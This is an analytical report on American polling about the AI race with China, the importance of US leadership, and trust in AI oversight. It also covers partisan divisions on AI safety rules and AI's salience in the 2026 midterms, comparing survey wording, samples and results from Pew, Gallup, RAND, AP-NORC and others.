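The Journalist's Resource describes a standard that helps with most of these problems. Pollsters who join the American Association for Public Opinion Research's Transparency Initiative agree to publish their questions in the order they asked them, with all the answer options. A reader who has the questionnaire can check a commissioned poll in a few minutes.

- Find the exact question behind the headline and look for missing words, such as "national" or "may".
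- See whether any politician or company actually supports the losing option.
- Check whether people could answer "not sure".
- Write down the cost that the question attaches to each option. If only one side has a cost, or neither does, the result doesn't show what people would give up.
- Read the questions that came earlier and count the arguments for each side. If the pollster asked the main question twice, use the first answer.
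- Look for a similar question from a pollster with no stake in the outcome, and recalculate both results without the "not sure" answers before comparing them.
- Check how the pollster found respondents, but don't stop there. Pew Research Center notes that even polls with random samples have gone badly wrong because of poor weighting.

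## Who Americans think is ahead, and how much it matters to them

The race argument is that safety rules could make America lose its lead over China. It should be most persuasive to people who think America is ahead and care about staying ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports on both views. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 2026, using its American Trends Panel, a probability panel.

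Three times as many people said China was more advanced in developing AI (36%) as said the United States was (12%). Another 18% thought the two countries were about equally advanced, and 33% weren't sure. Among people with an opinion, 55% said China was ahead, 27% said the two were about equal, and 18% said the United States was ahead.

| Group | US more advanced (%) | About equal (%) | China more advanced (%) | Not sure (%) |
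|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 12 | 18 | 36 | 33 |
| Republicans and leaners | 17 | 20 | 30 | 33 |
| Democrats and leaners | 9 | 16 | 43 | 32 |
| Men | 18 | 22 | 31 | 29 |
| Women | 7 | 14 | 41 | 37 |
| Chatbot users | 16 | 20 | 36 | 28 |
| Non-users | 9 | 16 | 36 | 38 |

Democrats were 13 points more likely than Republicans to say China was ahead. People often rate the country more favorably when their own party holds the White House, which could explain some of this gap. A poll taken under a Democratic president would test that idea, but Pew's release contains only the June 2026 figures.

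People who use AI chatbots were more likely than non-users to say the United States is ahead and less likely to be unsure, but they were no less likely to say China is ahead. Using chatbots, which in the United States come mostly from American companies, seems to go with a better opinion of American AI but not a worse opinion of Chinese AI.

The best American model was only 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rivals in March 2026, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in PixelMind AI's *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026). By that measure, 30% of adults gave one of the two most accurate answers to Pew's question: that the United States was ahead or that the countries were about equal.

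### Polls that put the United States ahead

TechNet found nearly the opposite in November 2025. Its pollster, Morning Consult, asked registered voters who was "leading the race in the development and implementation of artificial intelligence". Of these voters, 48% chose the United States, 25% chose China, and 25% were unsure. The table compares this result with four others.

| Poll | What people judged | US ahead (%) | Equal (%) | China or others ahead (%) | Not sure (%) |
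|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Which country is more advanced in AI | 12 | 18 | 36 | 33 |
| TechNet, November 2025 | Who is leading the AI race | 48 | Not offered | 27 | 25 |
| Public First, reported June 2026 | Which country leads in AI | 51 | None reported | 24 | 25 |
| Gallup, 2025 | Whether the US is moving ahead, keeping pace or falling behind | 12 | 34 | 22 | 32 |
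| YouGov, May 2026 | Which country is more advanced scientifically | 29 | 20 | 33 | 17 |

One difference is that TechNet's respondents could not say the two countries were equal, but this can explain only part of the gap. If everyone who chose "about equally advanced" in Pew's survey had chosen the United States instead, China would still have led by 36% to 30%. Removing an answer also should not make any remaining answer less popular, yet China's share was 11 points lower in TechNet's poll than in Pew's.

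The seven months between the two surveys don't explain the gap either. Public First, a British consultancy, released a poll a week before Pew's interviews began. Wilkins reports in *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI* that 51% of its American respondents said the United States was leading, 24% said China was and 25% didn't know. These figures are almost the same as TechNet's, so opinion is unlikely to have changed rapidly between November and June.

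The samples are a more plausible cause. TechNet surveyed registered voters and Pew surveyed all adults, but Public First's poll was not limited to voters and still agreed with TechNet's. Recruitment may matter more, because Morning Consult uses online volunteers while Pew recruits its panel at random. Volunteers probably use AI more than other people, but even the chatbot users in Pew's survey put China ahead, by 36% to 16%. Men and Republicans did too, so a sample with too many people from any one of these groups would still have put China ahead. Volunteers could still differ in ways that Pew's table doesn't cover.

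YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a survey of 1,068 adult citizens in May 2026, helps separate the effect of the sample from that of the wording, because it also used an opt-in panel but asked questions more like Pew's. In the survey, 33% said China was "more advanced scientifically" and 29% said the United States was, a difference within the margin of error. When respondents rated each country's AI research separately, 48% rated China's better than average or the best in the world, and 48% said the same of America's. Opt-in panels therefore don't always give the United States a large lead. This one didn't give China a large lead either, so some of China's lead in Pew's survey may come from Pew's sample.

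The remaining difference is between "leading" and "more advanced". A person might think America is leading because it has the best-known companies and spends the most money, but still believe China's technology is more advanced. In YouGov's survey, 12% called American AI research the best in the world and 6% said this of China's, which suggests that questions about first place may favor the United States. TechNet's respondents had also just answered a question that named ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, all American products.

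Reporters describe Public First's question differently, which makes it harder to compare. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) describes it as being about the dominant AI superpower, while The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes it as being about capability and innovation. Whatever the exact wording, respondents in 11 of the 15 countries put China ahead, including Canadians, by 40% to 27%.

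Differences in question wording probably explain much of the gap between the Pew and TechNet results, and differences in sample type probably explain some of the rest. A split-ballot test comparing "leading" with "more advanced" would show how much the wording matters.

This uncertainty affects how to read polls that present falling behind China as a consequence of AI safety rules. Only about one in eight Americans thinks the United States has a lead to lose if Pew's figures are right, compared with about half if TechNet's and Public First's are.

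### Gallup's question about other countries

Vigers and Lall report a milder judgment from 2025, when Gallup asked how the United States was doing compared with other countries, without singling out China. More people said it was falling behind (22%) than moving ahead (12%), but the largest group said it was keeping pace (34%), and 32% were unsure.

The shares of people who gave the most favorable answer and who were unsure are almost identical to Pew's. Both organizations used probability panels and offered a middle option. The results differ in how the other respondents split between the middle and unfavorable answers, which the wording could easily explain. Someone who thinks China is slightly ahead and every other country is far behind might say that the United States is "keeping pace". "Falling behind" describes a direction, not a position, so someone who thinks the United States is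 ahead but losing its lead could choose it.

In the same research, just 15% of Americans were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025). Americans were much more confident about the space race in 1965, when nearly half thought their country was ahead of Russia. Because the 1965 figure describes the situation at the time, it is more comparable to the 12% who said in 2025 that the United States was moving ahead.

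### How important people say it is to lead

After asking who was ahead, Pew asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Forty-three percent said it was extremely or very important, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too or not at all important.

Age made the largest difference. Leading was extremely or very important to 56% of people aged 65 and over, 51% of those aged 50 to 64, 37% of those aged 30 to 49 and 26% of those under 30. Among those under 30, a larger share (36%) said it had little or no importance. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call leading extremely or very important (54% and 34%), as were men compared with women (50% and 36%) and people with a bachelor's degree compared with those without one (50% and 39%).

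Democrats and women were more likely than Republicans and men to think China was ahead, but less likely to mind. Many people seem to believe China is ahead without considering it an emergency.

Some other polls report much greater enthusiasm for leading, mostly because pollsters group the answers differently. Gallup's 79%, for example, is almost double Pew's 43%.

| Poll | What people rated | Strongest answer | Broader group |
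|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Importance of the US being the world leader | 22% extremely important | 43% extremely or very; 77% at least somewhat |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Importance of having more advanced AI than other countries | Not reported | 79% important |
| RAND, spring 2025 | Importance of the US being the world leader | 37% gave 10 out of 10 | 72% gave 6 or more |
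| RAND, spring 2025 | Concern if China became the world leader | 38% gave 10 out of 10 | 72% gave 6 or more |
| TechNet, November 2025 | Concern that adversaries like China could be winning | 33% very concerned | 69% very or somewhat concerned |

Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) divides the 43% into 22% who said "extremely" important and 21% who said "very" important. Another 34% said "somewhat" important, which brings the total to 77%, two points below Gallup's figure. From the same survey, a campaigner could accurately report that 77% of Americans think leading in AI is important, or that fewer than a quarter think it is extremely important.

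In YouGov's poll, 53% of respondents said US companies should not share AI research with Chinese companies, and only 10% said they should. By comparison, 39% said they should share medical research.

### RAND's survey of American leadership

RAND, a research organization that does much of its work on security and public policy, surveyed 2,000 adults in its American Life Panel. Respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI development and use from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). They also rated how concerned they would be if China became the leader. RAND weighted the answers to represent the adult population.

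In RAND's survey, 37% gave American leadership a 10, compared with 22% who called it extremely important in Pew's. RAND's respondents may have used the top score more freely. Only 7% gave a 9, so many people who felt strongly seem to have chosen 10 over a number near it. Together, 9 and 10 drew about 45%, close to Pew's 43% for "extremely" and "very" important. Another 13% chose 5, and 15% gave a lower score.

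Men, older people and people with more than a high school education gave American leadership higher ratings, the same pattern that Pew found a year later. People who said they were more familiar with AI applications also rated it higher, even after RAND controlled for sex, education and age. But familiarity made no clear difference to how worried people were about a Chinese lead.

RAND concludes that many Americans value leadership because they see opportunities in AI, while fear of a Chinese lead reflects broader attitudes to China. This is plausible, but the survey can't show that learning about AI makes people value leadership. People already enthusiastic about AI may both use it more and want their country to excel at it. If RAND is right, advertisements about the benefits of American AI would appeal to somewhat different people than advertisements about the Chinese threat. The two ratings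 overlapped considerably but were far from interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.56.

### Whom the same people would trust with powerful AI

In its survey, RAND also asked how important it is to have a responsible organization monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, described as those that "rival or exceed human levels of capability". *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 48% of respondents gave this a 10 and 78% gave it a 6 or more.

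Oversight got more top scores than American leadership did (48% against 37%). The same people rated both on the same kind of scale, which makes this a better comparison than one between separate polls, though they didn't have to choose between the two goals. At least half of respondents must have rated both at 6 or more, since the shares who rated each that high, 72% and 78%, add up to 150%.

RAND then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Respondents could choose one answer from a randomly ordered list: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, or none of the above.

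"None of the above" was the most popular single answer. Among people who chose a way of managing AI, more than half picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership. Private firms and the US government had moderate support. So people who valued American dominance in AI did not generally want the US government to run the technology alone.

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as no opinion, but it could also mean that a person distrusts everyone on the list, which would be a strong opinion. The survey didn't offer "don't know", so there is no way to tell how many people meant each.

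The answers also reveal less about regulation than they might seem to, because someone could trust a partnership of companies and universities to operate a powerful system and still want Congress to write the rules for it. They are weak evidence of support for sharing control with China, since "multinational partnership" doesn't specify the countries. Many respondents may have pictured American allies, which would fit Gallup's finding that 42% wanted to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries.

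Sargent and colleagues also tested whether people's views on competition predicted their choice. They used a multinomial logit, a statistical model that estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of picking a given answer rather than a baseline answer, here "none of the above", with the other characteristics held constant. The model included the ratings of oversight, American leadership and concern about China, along with age, sex and household income.

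Each extra point of concern about a Chinese lead raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14% and private firms by about 11%. Someone who rated their concern at 10 would have roughly twice the odds of choosing the US government as an otherwise similar person who rated it at 5. Concern about China did not measurably affect the odds of choosing either kind of partnership or of saying that no oversight was necessary.

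The result for private firms gives the race argument some support, since people who want companies to run powerful AI may also want lighter rules. But worry about China increased trust in the government by at least as much, and its estimated effect on choosing no oversight was zero. If fear of China made people want AI to go unregulated, more of them should have chosen no oversight as their concern rose.

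People who placed more value on American leadership were more likely to choose every option, including no oversight, over "none of the above". The increase per point was about 31% for no oversight and 26% for the US government. That difference is small, and the estimate for no oversight is imprecise, probably because few people chose it. Valuing leadership seems mainly to go with having a definite view about who should manage AI.

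### Whether believing China is ahead makes people favor speed

Americans' beliefs about which country is ahead could plausibly make them more or less supportive of AI safety rules. People who think China is ahead may see no lead to protect, or they may want American companies to hurry and catch up. People who think America is ahead may feel there is time for safety tests, or they may worry about losing the lead.

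None of the polls discussed here breaks down the choice between safety and speed by this belief. However, Gallup asked the same people about the country's standing and about keeping safety rules even if they slow development. Only 9% of adults chose speed, and 22% thought the United States was falling behind. Even if everyone who chose speed also thought the country was falling behind, they would make up 41% of that group, so at least 59% of it did not choose speed.

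In a February and March 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 43% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on US competition with China over the next ten years, while only 5% expected a positive one. Another 22% expected the effects to balance out, and 30% weren't sure. Just 8% said the government had done too much to regulate AI, so at most 19% of those who expected a negative effect could have held that view. This limit is tighter than the previous one, though it concerns a different belief.

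In Annenberg's question, a "negative" effect could mean that AI will help China overtake the United States, which is a reason for speed, or that it will make the rivalry more dangerous, which is a reason for caution. Democrats were somewhat more likely than Republicans to expect a negative effect (47% and 40%). People aged 65 and over, who care most about leading, were less likely to expect one (36%) than any younger group.

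Comparisons of groups across polls suggest that how much people value leading is a better guide to their support for speed than who they think is winning. Dupont and colleagues found in 2024 that older, better educated and more right-wing people leaned slightly toward staying at the frontier. In Pew's survey, the same groups cared most about leading. Republicans, however, were less likely than Democrats to think China was ahead. Goddard reports that in September 2026, Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping a lead over other countries.

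This is suggestive, but the pattern within each party could be different. Democrats who think China is ahead might favor speed more than other Democrats do, even though Democrats as a whole favor it less than Republicans do. To check, a pollster would have to compare members of the same party who hold different beliefs about which country is ahead.

Pew's survey was large enough for at least a rough comparison between people who think China is ahead and people who think the United States is. Based on the weighted percentages, about 1,260 respondents chose China and about 420 chose the United States. If Pew had also asked them to choose between safety rules and speed, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would have been about 5.5 points before allowing for weighting.

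Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that beliefs about who is ahead shape views on safety rules. People who dislike the government, for example, might both doubt that America is winning and distrust government rules. An experiment could test the cause directly by showing a random half of respondents accurate evidence of American strengths in AI and the other half accurate evidence of Chinese strengths, then asking everyone the same question about a safety rule.

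## Republicans and Democrats in the polls of September 2026

In September 2026, leaders of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems called for a slowdown so that government regulation could catch up. President Trump resisted because he was concerned that China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). He was now using the argument about competition with China against the heads of the companies it is meant to help. Republican voters who usually follow him therefore had a new reason to oppose slower development. Pollsters questioned Americans about AI several times that month.

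### AP-NORC's question about speed

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults conducted from September 24 to 28, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast". The Associated Press and NORC paid for the poll, so no campaign influenced the questions.

The party groups include people who lean toward a party. AP-NORC (2026) gives a margin of error of 4.3 points for the 1,066 Democrats and 4.7 points for the 669 Republicans. The margin on the difference between them is about 6.4 points, so the true gap was probably between 16 and 28 points. It is less certain that a majority of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, since the true share could be as low as 49%.

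Most of the other Republicans were content with the pace. Republicans and people who lean Republican make up roughly 40% of American adults. Even if everyone who answered "too slow" came from this group, they would be only 20% of it, so at least 26% of Republicans must have said the pace was about right. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, may have been one of them. She told the Associated Press that she had "all the normal concerns" but that the speed didn't really bother her.

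"Too fast" can mean many things. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Someone with that worry may have no view on safety tests for powerful AI systems. The question also didn't mention China, so it measures unease about the pace of AI but not what people would give up to slow it.

AP-NORC addressed the race argument more directly when it asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 adults called human control of AI extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also gave a high rating to growing the economy and minimizing environmental harm. About half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with countries like China. Competition with China, the president's reason for resisting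 a slowdown, was the lowest rated of the six goals that Ortutay and Sanders describe.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competition with other countries highly, as in Pew's June survey, but similar shares of the two parties gave innovation a high rating. The race argument therefore seems to appeal to Republicans because of rivalry with China rather than greater enthusiasm for new technology in general. An advertisement about the benefits of innovation would probably not have the same effect on them.

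Democrats gave more weight to the environment than Republicans did. They were also more likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on environmental protection over the next ten years, by 58% to 37% in Annenberg's June and July 2026 survey. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), which covers a separate AP-NORC poll, reports that Americans as a whole became more concerned about AI's environmental effects over the previous year. People in both parties can worry about these effects and still disagree on whether the government should prioritize them.

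### Stopping or slowing down

Quinnipiac polled adults by phone on almost the same days, September 24 to 27, and offered them four views of what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent said the companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% said they should slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two views or had no opinion.

The combined 77% is 13 points higher than the share who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. A likely reason is that Quinnipiac mentioned safety evaluation, since people who don't think AI is developing too fast may still accept a pause for safety checks. News events can't explain the difference, because the interviews overlapped.

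These totals are compatible with wide disagreement between the parties. If three in ten respondents were Republicans, and everyone outside the 77% was a Republican, about three-quarters of Republicans would have rejected both stopping and slowing down. By the same calculation, at most 30% of Republicans could have rejected independent standards in Quinnipiac's question. The poll is therefore good evidence that most Republicans accept safety standards, but weak evidence that most want a slowdown.

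The Quinnipiac University Poll also reports that 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. The warnings from company leaders and the president's reply don't seem to have changed that view. When asked which worried them more, 52% named people using AI to harm humanity and 33% named AI agents acting on their own. Fear of misuse can support either side of the argument about China, because it can make a person want safety tests or want America to have the best systems before a hostile government does.

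### A poll of likely voters with no named sponsor

*Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page document, reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16. It names neither the pollster nor the sponsor. Its description of the method closely resembles those of the AI Policy Institute and of Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), but this doesn't show who paid for the survey, because different clients can use the same supplier. It may be a campaign poll, so it is safest to rely on it only where other polls agree.

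| Question | Answer | All (%) | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Independents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's handling of his job | Approve | 37 | 4 | 77 | 32 |
| | Disapprove | 61 | 95 | 23 | 63 |
| Trump's handling of AI policy | Approve | 19 | 4 | 40 | 15 |
| | Disapprove | 52 | 86 | 18 | 50 |
| | Not sure | 29 | 10 | 42 | 36 |
| What the respondent prioritizes in AI | Safety | 76 | 80 | 73 | 77 |
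| | Innovation | 12 | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| What Trump prioritizes in AI | Safety | 13 | 3 | 28 | 9 |
| | Innovation | 55 | 63 | 42 | 60 |

The result on safety and innovation agrees with Fox News's May poll, in which similar shares of both parties put the public interest ahead of innovation. As in the Fox question, neither option came with a downside. The 7-point difference between the parties could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

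Respondents answered two questions about Trump before choosing between safety and innovation. Those questions would probably have reminded people of their party loyalties and widened the gap between Republicans and Democrats, but the gap was still small.

Seventy-three percent of Republicans put safety first, but only 28% thought Trump did. At least 45% therefore put safety first without saying that he did too. This may be why many were unsure about his AI policy. Only 18% disapproved of him on AI, but 42% gave no opinion, which is the main reason their 40% approval on AI was 37 points below their approval of his work as president.

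### Why Trump's approval on AI ranged from 19% to 31%

AP-NORC found that 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, compared with 19% in *Trump and AI*. A third survey, UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), published on September 14, found that 23% of 1,000 respondents thought he had handled AI well and 57% poorly. The results are much closer when people without an opinion are excluded.

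| Poll (September 2026) | Positive (%) | Negative (%) | Neither (%) | Positive share of those with a view (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, adults | 31 | 67 | 2 | 32 |
| UMass Poll, adults | 23 | 57 | 20 | 29 |
| *Trump and AI*, likely voters | 19 | 52 | 29 | 27 |

AP-NORC gives respondents little room to be undecided. When people didn't say whether they approved of Trump's overall performance, it asked which way they leaned. On AI, only 2% ended up without an answer. *Trump and AI* offered "not sure" as an option, and 29% chose it.

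The remaining difference, 27% against 32%, also has a simple explanation. Republicans were four times as likely as Democrats to be unsure, and most Republicans with an opinion approved, so leaving out the unsure respondents removes many people who would have leaned toward Trump. If the unsure members of each group had divided in the same way as the rest of that group, approval would have been 4% among Democrats, 69% among Republicans and 23% among independents. The totals suggest that the three groups were about equal in size, so overall approval would have been about 32%, the same as in AP-NORC's poll.

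The 31% and 19% figures can describe the same public because the higher one includes many Republicans who back the president when a pollster asks them to choose, while the lower one reflects how few voters have a firmly favorable view of his AI policy. In UMass Poll's series, the share who said he had handled AI poorly rose by 7 points between March and September.

### How far apart the parties are on rules

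Several observers describe AI regulation as an unusually bipartisan subject. Steven Kull, director of the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, surveyed voters in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts before the midterm elections. In *Common Ground 2026* (2026), he says that Democrats and Republicans there broadly agree on an active federal role in regulating AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little.

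Annenberg's figures on AI regulation, from its survey in February and March 2026, were 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. That 24-point gap is small for American politics, but ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* overstates how small. The article, which covers the same survey, puts the usual gap between the parties at 65 to 76 points and says that on AI regulation it "shrinks to almost nothing".

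Demand Progress made a fairer comparison in November 2025 by asking the same 2,257 likely voters parallel questions about regulation of AI and government regulation of business in general. On AI, 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans worried more about too little regulation than too much. On business in general, 65% of Democrats still worried more about too little, but 61% of Republicans worried more about too much. Many Republicans who distrust regulation in general seem to make an exception for AI. Most Republicans (58%) also said they did not trust AI companies to give safety enough priority, as did 78% of Democrats.

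Some evidence of agreement between the parties is weaker than it looks. The Miami Herald reports that 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans told Annenberg that Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump, but the other 78% of each party could still have held opposite views. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public should decide the future of AI, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, but few voters of any party would choose the billionaires. That poll of 1,502 registered voters was conducted for a new organization from Alex Bores, a New York Democrat whom the AI industry had opposed in a congressional race.

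The size of the party gap depends partly on whether a question is about the policy people want or how things are going now. For comparison with AP-NORC on how things are going, a YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist from May 29 to June 1 found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly.

| Poll | View | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
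| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88 | 79 | 9 |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Put the public interest ahead of innovation | 83 | 77 | 6 |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Put safety ahead of innovation | 80 | 73 | 7 |
| YouGov, June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71 | 66 | 5 |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80 | 58 | 22 |
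| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76 | 54 | 22 |

Republicans and Democrats differed by 6 to 9 points on the policy they wanted, but by 22 points on two of the three questions about the present. Republicans' reluctance to criticize their own president's government would explain why the gap was much larger in Annenberg's poll than in Gallup's. YouGov's result doesn't fit this pattern, so party loyalty can't be the whole explanation.

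In the Annenberg poll, only 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans said the government had done too much to regulate AI, at a time when the country had little AI regulation. The parties disagreed mainly over whether the government had done about the right amount, which 31% of Republicans thought it had, compared with 12% of Democrats.

### Divisions inside each party

In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that favors AI regulation, polled 750 Republican voters on a disagreement within their party (ARI 2026). It asked which of two quotations was closer to their beliefs. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had said, "We've got to let the private sector cook". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said, "We're going to make sure that things stay safe". Of the voters, 71% chose Bessent's quotation, 12% chose Sacks's, and 17% weren't sure.

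The question quoted two men who had both served in the Trump administration, which was a clever choice because respondents could pick either without feeling disloyal to the president. But the quotations were not evenly matched, since few people object to things staying safe and Bessent's words did not commit the government to any particular rule. ARI's next question is more useful. Seventy-one percent of these Republicans wanted the law to require independent security tests for the most advanced AI systems, 17% preferred voluntary tests by the companies, and 12% wanted no testing standards. The sponsor chose the wording, and the question didn't mention what the tests would cost, but the voluntary option was close to what much of the industry wants.

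The clearest division pollsters have measured among Republicans is between the president's most committed supporters and the rest. POLITICO's May poll found MAGA voters evenly split between prioritizing safe AI and beating China, while 54% of other Trump voters chose safety. Data centers divide Republicans in a similar way. UMass Poll found that Republicans opposed having one built nearby by 52% to 18%, but the strongest MAGA supporters opposed it by only 42% to 25%. The president has promoted AI development, and his most committed supporters seem the most willing to accept it.

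Commentators also divide Republicans into populists and religious conservatives who distrust the technology companies, and business interests and technology donors who want light rules. Conservative organizations disagree along roughly these lines. The Institute for Family Studies, for example, opposes preemption, while the industry's political committees want a single national framework. The same division is much harder to show among voters, because pollsters have rarely reported answers on AI rules by religion or ties to business, and major donors are too few to appear in a national sample. A poll would also miss most of the donors' influence, which comes from money.

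Less is known about divisions among Democrats. They may be more divided over how to regulate AI than over whether to regulate it. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, they split evenly between banning a local data center and allowing one with guardrails. Preemption also divides them. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan is a sponsor of the bill that critics say would cap state rules, while most Democrats in Demand Progress's poll wanted their leaders to oppose a preemption bill.

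### Whether the gap is growing

To find a trend, a pollster has to repeat the same question to similar samples. Annenberg did this in early 2026 and again in the summer, and 1,241 people answered both times.

| View | Democrats, spring → summer (%) | Republicans, spring → summer (%) | Gap, spring → summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77 → 80 | 53 → 58 | 24 → 22 |
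| Government has done too much | 9 → 8 | 7 → 9 | 2 → 1 |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | 45 → 41 | 38 → 36 | 7 → 5 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 57 → 69 | 39 → 54 | 18 → 15 |

The gap between the parties narrowed slightly in every row, though by no more than chance could produce. Only opposition to data centers clearly changed, rising by similar amounts in both parties. The figures give no sign that the parties were moving apart on regulation, but they cover only four months, and both surveys came before the September argument over a slowdown.

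Support for labeling deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) has also stayed bipartisan. Researchers at the University of Maryland found that 83% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats wanted the law to require labels on publicly shared deepfakes. Overall support was 80%, compared with 83% in 2024, so a change of president made little difference. But labels are easy to agree on because they cost AI companies little and have almost nothing to do with China.

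On Pew's question about AI in daily life, the parties converged for a time. The share of Democrats who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 46% in 2023 to 51% in 2025, according to Mahoning Matters. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* puts the Republican share at 50%. In the same period, Republicans had more trust than Democrats did that the United States would regulate AI well. This is to be expected under a Republican president and doesn't mean that Democrats wanted less regulation.

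Republicans' and Democrats' general feelings about AI may have started to diverge since then. The Washington Times (2026) reports a corporate reputation survey in which 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. People often misremember their past opinions, so this is weaker evidence than asking the same question twice would provide. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) did repeat a question. From early September to early October, the share of Americans with a favorable view of AI rose from 42% to 46%, and the unfavorable share fell from 51% to 45%. Republicans were more favorable than the country as a whole. Public warnings from industry leaders do not seem to have turned people against the technology.

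The party gap on the speed of AI development was 5 points in YouGov's June poll and 22 points in AP-NORC's September poll, but differences between the polls may explain much of the increase. Republicans were 12 points less likely to say AI was moving too fast in the September poll, and Democrats were 5 points more likely. The president's stand against a slowdown would be an obvious cause of such a shift. However, the results also differ by age, and age patterns should not have changed so quickly. In YouGov's poll, adults under 45 were more likely than older people to be satisfied with the pace, while in AP-NORC's, people under 30 were more worried than those aged 60 and over. This suggests that the polls reached different kinds of people or that respondents understood the question differently. Annenberg, which used a probability panel as AP-NORC did, had already found party gaps of 22 to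 24 points on regulation before September, so the larger gap may be an old one that didn't appear among YouGov's online volunteers.

### Agreement on rules and disagreement about China

These results may mean that both parties prefer safety rules, Democrats more strongly. Or the parties may agree only while the rules seem to have no drawbacks, and would split if the rules meant China would lead in AI.

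The evidence for a partisan split comes from Republicans' answers about other countries. They rate competition with China higher than Democrats do, and in Fox News's May poll they were less willing to coordinate AI regulation with other countries. The even division among MAGA voters in POLITICO's poll also suggests a partisan split, as does Goddard's report that in September Trump's voters were especially likely to put keeping the lead first.

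However, mentioning China has not always divided the parties. In the 2024 McLaughlin survey, reading about China shifted Republicans' and Democrats' views by similar amounts. Fox News's December 2025 question also mentioned China, and Balara reported majorities for caution in every group. In Change Research's April 2026 poll, Republicans who supported stricter rules still outnumbered those who opposed them.

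These results came before the president argued publicly against the companies' call for a slowdown, and that timing may matter more than the wording. Voters often adopt a trusted leader's view of an unfamiliar policy. In *Trump and AI*, 42% of Republicans had not yet made up their minds about his AI policy, which left him many people to try to persuade. But many of them already preferred safety, and changing an existing preference is harder than giving an opinion to people who have none.

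The evidence so far better supports the view that Republicans and Democrats share a preference for rules than the view that they are split. Polls by sponsors with different interests have repeatedly found this preference, and it appears among Republicans even when no Democrat is part of the choice, as in ARI's survey. The evidence for a split comes mostly from Republicans' priorities and from the president's strongest supporters. POLITICO's May question can't show how far the parties differ, because it went only to people who had voted for Trump. A 42% to 42% tie among those voters would indicate a wide party gap if Democrats had chosen safety by 80% to 10%, but a much narrower one if they had chosen it by 50% to 35%.

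For a Republican in Congress, voting for mandatory safety tests would be riskier in a primary than in a general election. Most Republicans and most independents say they favor the tests. But the president's strongest supporters have more influence in a primary, where an opponent could say the vote helped China, and about half of those supporters might agree.

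## AI as a voting issue in the 2026 midterm elections

A legislator who votes against a popular AI safety bill loses an election over it only if enough people care about AI to change their votes. An issue's salience is how much it affects the way people vote. After the midterm elections of November 2026, a Republican pollster found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Yet more than half of voters told exit pollsters that AI data centers had been a major factor. The results differ mostly because the pollsters measured salience differently.

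### How pollsters measure salience

The oldest method is an open-ended question. Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" *Government, immigration top Americans' concerns* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 29% named the government or political leadership, 20% immigration, 11% the economy in general and 8% inflation or high prices. Every other issue, including AI, drew fewer answers than each of these four.

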